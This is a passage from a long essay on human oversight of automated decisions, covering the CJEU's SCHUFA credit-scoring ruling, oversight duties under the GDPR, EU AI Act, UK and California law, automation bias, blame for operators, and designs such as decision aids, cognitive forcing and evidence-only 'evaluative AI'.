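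After the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

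The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), of 7 December 2023, divides the article into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and its effect must be serious enough. SCHUFA plainly produced its scores automatically, but a commentary by Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was less clear whether a score could count as a decision.

The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. It read "decision" broadly, partly because the regulation does not define the word and its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". In assessing the score's effect, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

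The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no further explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided such authorisation.

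The ruling resembles the argument that analysis can displace the decision-maker, since both depend on what determined the result, regardless of who signed it. But a manager in the situation Eilon describes who hands over only prediction keeps the choice criterion, and SCHUFA supplies only a prediction. Suppose it puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 88 per cent. A bank that requires 90 per cent refuses him, while one that requires 85 per cent lends to him. The score is the same, so the banks' cut-offs must also be part of the decision.

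The Court counted an act as a decision if it affected the person seriously enough, so a single refusal can involve one decision by the agency and another by the bank. This is a sensible way to ensure that somebody owes the applicant an explanation, but it does not settle which of them exercised judgement.

Whether SCHUFA makes a decision also depends on how its customers use its calculations. The same calculation could be a decision if sent to a bank that nearly always follows it, but only information if sent to a bank whose officers study each file. The Court did not need to ask whether the first bank's officers still exercised judgement, because Article 22 protects the applicant, not the officer's autonomy.

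### What the law requires of the person

Four laws now deal with the human part in such decisions, though two of them do not yet apply.

| Law | When the duty arises | What a person must do, or be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with serious effects | Intervene, hear the applicant's view and consider her challenge | Applies since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Use of a "high-risk" AI system | Understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override it or stop it | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
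| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without "meaningful human involvement" | Intervene and consider a challenge, as under the GDPR | Enacted June 2025 |
| California Senate Bill 947 | An employer relies mainly on a system to discipline or dismiss someone | Corroborate the result | Applies from 1 July 2027 |

Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to involve a person. It sets no standard for what that person must contribute. The SCHUFA ruling makes this tactic less useful when an outside agency supplies the score, but it leaves open whether Article 22 applies to a bank that calculates its own scores and has an officer confirm them.

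The British Act supplies part of the missing standard. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling (automated evaluation of a person) produced the result. It would be hard to argue that an officer who presses a key without looking is meaningfully involved. However, the Act also lets organisations automate more decisions than before. Unless a decision uses specially protected data, such as health records, an organisation can generally leave it to a computer if it tells the person and lets her comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A bank that fails the test may therefore have to provide these safeguards, but not give its officers a larger role.

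The EU AI Act comes closest to protecting the decision-maker's competence. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

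Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much, since students who had been told about errors of omission missed just as many events. Article 14 also concerns whether an officer *can* override the system, so a bank could comply and still punish her for doing so. She might argue that someone who fears for her job lacks the authority that Article 26 requires, but she cannot rely on that article yet because the EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. The start date for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

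California's governor signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on it *primarily*, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer fails to corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* adds that the employee must receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated its output. The law is narrower than a bill vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring and promotion.

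The California law requires the reviewer to find evidence for the decision, which goes further than giving her the power to reject it. But she may look for that evidence in the same data the system used. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer because his scanner, which is faulty, recorded only half as many parcels as his colleagues' did. The reviewer will find the same low number in the scanning log, and she will learn about the fault only if she talks to him or his supervisor. The law also doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer may claim that the system's output was just one factor among several and that the decision therefore didn't need corroboration.

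### Whether people can perform the oversight

All these rules assume that a person can make good use of the time, information and authority they provide. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they rested on this assumption without testing it. He argues that, on the available evidence, people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. The policies then do harm, because they make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer any complaint about an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the official takes the blame.

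One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its method secret. The court allowed judges to use such scores as long as a score did not determine the sentence and judges received written warnings about its limitations. Both Loomis and OQ faced a score with secret weights, but the Wisconsin court treated the judge's discretion as a safeguard, while the CJEU attached little importance to the bank's discretion. The facts partly explain the difference, since the Wiesbaden court had found that banks nearly always followed a low score, whereas Loomis's judge had given other reasons for the sentence.

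Green also discusses facial recognition in Detroit, where the chief of police said the software alone would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time. The department continued to use it, on the understanding that officers would investigate each match before they arrested anyone. After a wrongful arrest, the department disciplined officers.

The chief's figure came from a remark rather than a measurement, but it shows how much such a policy can demand. At that rate, four of every 100 matches would be right and 96 wrong. If officers accepted all four right matches and caught 95 per cent of the wrong ones, about five wrong matches would get through. More than half of the people they then pursued would be innocent, even though the officers had misjudged only about five matches in 100. It would be odd to blame those errors simply on the officers' carelessness.

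Spatola (2026) shares Green's worry in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Spatola observes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy, from the White House's framework to state bills, but doubts that having a person look at the output is enough to preserve accountability.

But the evidence suggests that human overseers can be of some use. The call workers in Allegheny County followed faulty scores less often than sound ones, and the dermatologists switched to right answers more readily than to wrong ones. Both groups still missed errors, which matters a great deal if the policy relies on people to make a bad system safe, but less if they only have to improve a good one.

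The kind of oversight also affects what the officer can know about a case. An officer who confirms 60 scores a day has little to go on except the score, whereas one who hears an appeal can learn from the applicant that he missed two payments because he was in hospital. Experiments on people reading recommendations are therefore weak evidence about the human intervention that Article 22 guarantees, which can bring in facts that the system never had. Even so, the officer hearing the appeal needs permission to act on what she learns.

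Oversight rules may also give employees something to bargain with. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an officer who wants more time per file will be able to say that the bank owes its overseers training and support, rather than relying only on her manager's goodwill. If lawmakers dropped the requirement for human involvement without replacing it, some organisations would automate the whole decision and keep the same flawed score.

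Green accepts that human oversight may improve. In place of the requirement, he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the oversight they propose works. The public would then review and approve the justification before the agency adopted the system. Under this process, the Detroit police would have had to show that officers could reliably reject false matches. The process would also be slow and costly, especially for a small agency, and public approval could make a poor system look respectable. But Green's objection is hard to answer for any rule that requires a human reviewer and never checks what the reviewer achieves.

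### Feeling less responsible and taking more blame

Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the consequences of their actions. Her medical example is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates how severely ill patients are and can help doctors decide when further treatment is futile. It predicts outcomes better for groups than for individuals, and its designers recommended it only for consultation. But if its predictions keep proving accurate, a tired doctor may begin to treat them as the decision and tell herself that the computer was responsible for turning off the life support.

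Cummings draws partly on Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which an experimenter told people to give electric shocks to a stranger (who was acting). She reports that 70 per cent refused when they could see the stranger, but only 35 per cent when he was out of sight and contact. This supports her claim that distance from a victim makes harm easier. The experiments don't show that a recommendation on a screen has the same effect, since the participants took their orders from a person. She also cites more relevant evidence from interviews in which 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. The group is small, and interviews about responsibility can't show how the students would act.

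A doctor who feels less responsible for a decision has less reason to examine the system's prediction, so her judgement can weaken even if she has the skill and authority to disagree. Some distance from responsibility may also help her, because a doctor who felt the full weight of every death might make worse decisions or leave the profession. The distance becomes a problem when it removes her reason to think as well as some of her distress.

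Other people may still hold the human decision-maker fully responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for something she had little control over, and this protects the system and its reputation.

Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Managers had ignored ongoing trouble with filters in the water system. When workers tried to clear a blockage, they accidentally cut off the flow of water and the reactor shut down. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much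 water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission described systemic problems, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made it worse, but she argues that people concentrated on them and paid less attention to the designers who had left out the indicator and the managers who had put off the repairs. She chose famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often people assign blame this way.

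The operators at Three Mile Island took the blame for overriding an automatic safety system, and the Detroit officers faced discipline for trusting a match. Agreeing with the system therefore protects the decision-maker only until someone notices the harm. On an ordinary day the loan officer faces no consequences for agreeing, and she may come to hold the computer responsible for each refusal. If a rejected applicant later sues, the bank's lawyers can produce a policy that required her to exercise independent judgement in every case, and a log showing that she approved the refusal in eleven seconds.

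## Support that strengthens the person's own judgement

The loan officer who approved a refusal in eleven seconds had little information besides a score and a recommendation. The bank could have shown her the two missed payments next to ten years of regular ones, suggested a smaller loan as a third option, and told her how often similar applicants had repaid. She would then have had more information to weigh than a paper file gave her, and could have done so faster.

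Support can also show a person where her decisions are inconsistent. Suppose the store manager orders 120 units one week and 80 the next, with the same forecast. If she is trying to minimise expected cost, the first order makes sense only if a missing unit costs more than £9.33, and the second only if it costs less than £1.71. A program that pointed this out would still leave both orders to her. She might reply that the fridge was broken in the second week, or realise that a customer's complaint had swayed her in the first.

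People sometimes know what they value but can't apply it without help. The piano teacher, for example, couldn't use her preference for good months to choose a treatment until somebody had counted the good months under each one.

### Patient decision aids

The best evidence that support can have these benefits comes from patient decision aids. These are leaflets, videos or websites for patients who have a medical decision to make. They explain the decision, describe the benefits and harms of each option, and help patients work out what matters most to them. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) studied these aids for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Their paper, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions, such as whether to have cancer screening or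 a joint replacement, and compared an aid with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

| Outcome | Effect of the aid | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 | High |
| Informed choice that matches the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | Moderate |
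| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 | High |

The result for informed choices that match the patient's values comes closest to measuring autonomy, because it combines competence and values. If 40 in 100 patients would make such a choice with usual care, about 70 would with an aid. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a summary for the public, explains that certainty is only moderate because few of the trials reported this outcome. Consultations were only 1.5 minutes longer when patients used the aid with their clinician, and no longer than usual when they used it beforehand.

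*Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids*, a smaller review of trials on breast reconstruction after a mastectomy, found that the aids may improve knowledge and satisfaction but had no effect on informed choice. The certainty of that last finding was very low, so it hardly contradicts the larger review, but people can learn facts without choosing any differently.

These trials also don't establish what would help a professional. A patient typically makes one unfamiliar decision about her own body and has a strong reason to think about it, whereas a loan officer decides on 60 files a day, all concerning other people's money. Because the trials compared aids with usual care, they also can't show whether patients would have chosen better or worse with a ranked list of treatments.

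### Asking for the person's judgement first

One simple way to protect a professional's judgement is to ask for it before showing the advice. A loan officer, for example, reads the file, enters "approve" or "decline", and only then sees the system's score. The score can't influence her first reading, and if it differs from her answer, she has to decide which to believe. For clinical settings, Margondai and colleagues recommend systems that require users to commit to a judgement before seeing a recommendation.

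*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decision support for medical emergencies. Participants chose an action while watching a case, then made a final decision against a countdown. They worked without AI, with an AI summary of the patient's information, or with the summary and a recommendation. Several participants said the recommendation made them reflect when it contradicted their first choice. One said it mostly confirmed an existing plan. In three cases with a recommendation, the participant ran out of time before deciding, which suggests that emergencies leave little time to reconsider.

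The physicians who used CORA, the medical question-answering system, also answered before seeing its advice, but they still gave up some right answers when it contradicted them. In both studies, everyone gave an initial judgement, so neither can show whether seeing the advice first would have made people do worse.

The method also depends on how seriously people take the first answer. An officer who is behind on her target can enter "decline" for every file and correct it once the score appears. A bank could discourage this by occasionally withholding the score, so that her first answer stands, but applicants would then suffer from any mistakes.

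### Making people pause

Asking people for their own answer before they see the system's advice is one form of cognitive forcing, a set of designs that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. Other designs impose a wait or temporarily withhold information. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. In medicine, for example, a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first.

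*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two ordinary ways of explaining AI advice and with no AI, in an experiment with 199 participants. People relied less on wrong advice with the forcing designs than with the explanations. People who enjoy mental effort, described as having a high "need for cognition", benefited more on average. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) also notes that participants often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

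Forcing can also make people reject good advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) report in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that participants in the 2021 experiment also relied less on correct advice. Although the participants may have been thinking more, the paper reports no statistically significant improvement in accuracy over people without AI.

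Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements about violence. The methods were especially ineffective among people low in need for cognition, who presumably needed the most help.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether cognitive forcing helps people who review longer pieces of AI work. They had 214 people review AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before the final review, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind each step of the plan. A second group considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

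According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively without adding to mental workload. People who answered those questions did overrely significantly less than people who considered changed steps, but neither group differed significantly from the people who did no exercise, so the experiment doesn't establish that either exercise reduced overreliance. Participants rated the exercise about changed steps as more helpful, although the people who did it accepted the most faulty work.

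In the raw figures, the group that examined assumptions gave the most accurate feedback. But after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, that group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of people who did no exercise. An adjustment can reverse a result, but a reversal this large needs an explanation. Until there is one, the experiment gives employers little reason to add questions about assumptions to their software.

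### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller argued that designers should give up the usual approach, in which a system recommends an answer and justifies it. He proposed "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the conclusion to the user. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) quotes his aim of supplying "evidence to support or refute human judgements". *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes how such a system would help a dermatologist assess a skin lesion. It would rule out unlikely conditions, present a few plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and list the features that support or contradict each. The dermatologist could start with her own suspicion and look for evidence against it.

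*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues that included this kind of balanced analysis and a more confrontational design, which listed only the evidence against the user's preferred answer. A confrontational system is less likely to give way to every objection, but it could make someone who was right to begin with doubt their answer.

Benk and Miller (2026) tested evaluative AI on 290 people from the United Kingdom in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. Participants saw sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a given theme connected some of the words. They did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. Some participants had no AI help, and the rest had one of four kinds of help based on AI outputs that were right 70 per cent of the time.

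Benk and Miller wanted to know how much evidence people required before they said yes, so they used signal detection theory. This separates a person's ability to tell real cases from false ones from her threshold for accepting a case as real. The threshold is

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where *H* is the share of real cases she accepts, *F* is the share of false ones she accepts, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower *c* means that she requires less evidence.

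Suppose two investigators at a bank each examine 100 guilty and 100 innocent customers. The first catches 80 of the guilty and wrongly accuses 20 of the innocent. The second catches 90 and wrongly accuses 30. Both are right about 160 of the 200 customers, so the bank couldn't tell from accuracy alone that the second accuses ten more innocent customers. The difference appears in their response bias, *c*, which is 0 for the first and about −0.38 for the second.

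The experiment found a pattern of this kind. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but their thresholds did.

| Help given | Threshold compared with people who had no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | 0.19 lower |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | 0.34 lower |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | 0.21 lower |
| Evidence and uncertainty, no recommendation | 0.09 lower (not significant) |

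People who saw evidence without a recommendation took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. For a loan officer who reviews 60 files a day, the same difference would add about 20 minutes of work.

Benk and Miller conclude that evaluative AI preserves people's own standard of evidence. Its estimated effect on that standard was close to zero, but the result is also statistically compatible with a drop as large as the one caused by a plain recommendation. Participants without AI applied a very strict standard, so a slightly lower one may not have been worse. But a lower standard still differs from the one they would have used alone, which matters for autonomy even if it does no harm.

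They also suggest that experts are just as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task didn't affect the threshold. But the participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, so the evidence for this is weak. A radiologist has spent years learning the consequences of missing a cancer, and her threshold may be harder to move.

None of the four kinds of help made people significantly more accurate than working alone, so for this task evaluative AI took extra time without improving results. Users may not welcome it either. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, participants ranked both AI versions as more effective than no AI, but only the version with recommendations was significantly more popular overall than no AI, and that difference was only just significant.

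### Why explanations can increase overreliance

Participants in Benk and Miller's experiment lowered their threshold most when a recommendation came with an explanation. One reason may be that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, as some physicians may have done with CORA's citations.

Another problem is that an explanation usually gives reasons for only one answer. A loan officer who reads "declined because of irregular income" starts to consider whether irregular income is a good reason to decline. She may agree that it is and never ask whether the applicant's savings outweigh it, because the explanation doesn't mention savings.

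Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit, so an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, it is much quicker to check the answers in a completed crossword against the clues than to think of them.

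By this account, "declined because of two missed payments in March" is a useful explanation because the officer can check it against the file. A chart of how 140 variables contributed to the score is much less useful, since checking it would take longer than assessing the applicant from scratch. Good explanations are therefore easiest to provide when the evidence is simple, which is also when the officer needs them least.

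A system can also show only part of a solution, so that people have to finish the reasoning themselves. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but worked less well than complete solutions. Making people do more of the reasoning doesn't always improve their judgement, particularly if the missing part would have revealed the error.

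### Roles, warnings and friction

Buijsman and colleagues, who argue that decision support can erode both competence and values, propose three remedies. They are sceptical of current explanation techniques and focus on how people and systems work together.

They first recommend defining roles so that people have tasks of their own. If a person's main job is to correct a system, she rarely finds an error, her attention drifts, and she gets little practice. They cite a study in which consultants' problem-solving was 23 per cent worse when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports. In breast-cancer screening, by contrast, a Swedish study replaced one of the two usual radiologists with an AI that read the images independently. A patient went on to further assessment if either reader flagged her. This saved a great deal of work and found more cancers. Another example is a car that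 gives hints through the steering wheel and accelerator pedal but leaves the driving to the person. Researchers observed no slowing of drivers' reactions.

These studies tested safety and performance, so any gain in autonomy is an inference. The radiologist reads every image without advice, so she keeps practising. But she no longer controls the outcome alone, because the AI can flag a patient she has cleared. Separate roles therefore protect her judgement about the image better than her authority over what happens next. Separate roles also don't suit every job. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can only help effectively with programming if it works on the same code as the programmer. For such work they suggest regular unaided practice, though they know of no study that has tested whether practice helps people recognise when an AI is failing.

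In a follow-up paper, *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) again call the system's role crucial to preserving autonomy, even when the system gives estimates of uncertainty, so specifying that role may still matter.

Their second remedy is to build in "defeaters", information that gives the user a reason to doubt the advice in a particular case. A defeater can be evidence that the system may be unreliable, for example because the applicant is unlike anyone in its training data, or evidence that a different conclusion is right. With NarxCare, the opioid risk score, a second program could flag prescriptions written by a vet, so that the doctor would know that some of the painkillers were for a dog.

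Suppose a system is right about 900 of 1,000 loan applications, and a warning appears on 100 applications, including 40 of the 100 that the system gets wrong. The system is right about only 60 of the flagged applications. If a loan officer would be right about 80 of them, her judgement does the most good there, so she should decide those herself and follow the system on the other 900. This raises the number of right decisions from 900 to 920.

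The gain depends on her being good at unusual cases, which may also be the ones she finds hardest. It also depends on the warning being selective. If it appeared on 500 applications and still caught only 40 errors, the system would be right in 92 per cent of the flagged cases, and she would soon learn to ignore the warning. Buijsman and colleagues say that empirical evidence on defeaters "is still wanting", so both conditions need testing.

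The third remedy, support for reflection, is meant to protect values. Buijsman and colleagues want designers to add "positive friction", a deliberate interruption that makes people notice what they are doing and why. Before an oncologist accepts a ranking, the program might prompt her to state which outcome matters most to this patient. The researchers also want systems to adapt to different users' values, so that people don't have to keep resisting recommendations based on someone else's values.

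They call for more research on whether friction supports reflection. The experiments on cognitive forcing don't settle this, because they counted factual mistakes, and a person may catch every factual error and still absorb the system's priorities. To test the proposal, researchers would have to record people's values beforehand and see whether those who experienced friction noticed more of the changes in their values.

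Adaptation could also discourage reflection. A program that has learned an official's priorities will mostly produce advice that matches what he already thinks, so it won't override his values, but it will give him less reason to examine them. Designers may therefore have to balance friction against adaptation, and nobody has established how much of either is enough.

### Supporting an expert who remains responsible

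Some experts may need no advice about the decision itself. While developing a system with hospitals in Lyon, Richard, Mayag and colleagues (2020) asked in *What does it mean to provide decision support* how to help a competent doctor who will have to answer for the diagnosis. They reviewed 49 articles on support for consultations and found that diagnostic systems seemed useful but that acceptance among doctors was generally low.

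They trace the problem to the "Greek Oracle" model of the 1970s and 1980s, in which the doctor answered a program's questions about symptoms and was supposed to follow its diagnosis. Critics had begun to reject the model by the late 1980s, but it partly returned after 2000 as governments looked for ways to reduce medical error.

Richard and colleagues propose an "adjustive" approach for ordinary consultations, in which the system gives doctors the patient data they need when they need it. A doctor who suspects that a patient's cough comes from a new blood-pressure drug would see when he started taking it, without having to search 80 pages of records. She would still have to make the connection herself. This suits a doctor who knows what to look for, but it won't help her with a rare disease she hasn't thought of. Someone must also decide which data she needs, and that choice can influence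 her even if the system never recommends a diagnosis.

Managers have more varied decisions, and Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis, in *Dancing with the algorithm*, suggest changing the system's role as a decision proceeds. They interviewed 122 senior professionals in Italian organisations that use AI and held two focus groups with experts. From these they developed a framework with four phases, which managers may go through repeatedly:

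- While *framing* a decision, managers work out what the problem is. AI can search large amounts of data for signals, but it can also draw attention away from what people in the organisation know and have never written down.
- While *evaluating* options, they can use forecasts and simulations. The danger is that whatever is easy to measure crowds out the rest.
- When they *commit* to an option, they have to supply their own reasons. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis warn of "delegated authorship", in which a manager borrows the system's reasons to protect her reputation.
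- While they *enact* the decision, AI can monitor progress, but a person has to explain its purpose to those who carry it out.

Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis argue that some of a manager's responsibility can't be delegated, and that organisations should establish "epistemic friction", meaning regular, structured challenges to the AI's output. For example, a board deciding whether to close a factory might use AI to forecast costs but require the director who proposes the closure to defend it in her own words, without slides.

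The framework is more useful than a general instruction to keep a human in charge, because it identifies a different danger in each phase. But interviews show how managers describe their autonomy, which may differ from how much they have. A fixed division by phase might also come too late. If an AI has already framed the problem as "which factory should we close?", a director who speaks without slides can defend her choice sincerely and never ask whether the company needs to close any.

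### When the system is much more accurate

All these designs try to keep the person thinking, which may be a bad idea if the system's decisions are much more accurate than the person's. Suppose a diagnostic program diagnoses 95 per cent of patients correctly and a doctor 80 per cent, and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong. If she follows it for 1,000 patients, 50 get the wrong diagnosis, compared with 200 if she decides for herself.

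The argument against accepting worse care to preserve a doctor's autonomy starts with the patients. They came to be treated, and most would be appalled to learn that their doctor had set aside a better answer for that reason. A profession's discretion is usually justified by the good it does for the people it serves, so the justification weakens when discretion harms them. Richard and colleagues cite *To Err Is Human*, a 2000 report by the American Institute of Medicine, which concluded that preventable medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year. The governments that brought recommendations back were responding to evidence like this.

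A doctor who defers to the program for good reasons also keeps some autonomy. Some lost abilities don't matter much. Buijsman and colleagues, for example, see no problem if a programmer becomes worse at writing code alone but produces better code with an AI.

Margondai and colleagues, however, argue that organisations must accept the burden of maintaining people's abilities if they want meaningful control. They want organisations to schedule unaided work and measure how well people do it, as the armed forces measure whether equipment is ready for use. The 95 per cent describes the program's past performance, which may fall when a hospital buys a new scanner or a new disease appears. If every doctor has stopped judging cases, the hospital may not notice the fall for months. By then the harm to patients could exceed the harm that occasional unaided work would have caused. Independent doctors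 also make different mistakes, so a second opinion can catch them, while a single program can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

This argument justifies keeping enough skill to detect and handle failures, but not having the doctor decide all 1,000 cases alone. Its strength depends on how likely a serious failure is, which is hard to estimate. The doctor's autonomy also matters here as a means to her patients' safety. Someone who thinks that professionals have a right to exercise their own judgement would want to protect more of that autonomy, but would have to explain why patients should accept a greater risk of harm. A patient's choice of a less effective treatment after using a decision aid doesn't raise the same difficulty, because she bears most of the consequences herself.

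Some ways of keeping up a skill pose little risk to patients. A doctor can practise on old cases whose outcome the hospital already knows. She can also diagnose one patient in 20 before she sees the program's answer, then compare the two before treatment starts. Diagnosing first takes extra time but needn't lead to more wrong diagnoses, as long as she doesn't cling to her first answer. There is no time for this in an emergency that allows only seconds, so doctors who work in emergencies would have to practise on simulated patients.

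The conflict is also limited to questions with a right answer. An oncologist can adopt a program's survival estimates for all three treatments unchanged and still ask the piano teacher how she wants to spend her remaining months before anyone ranks the treatments.
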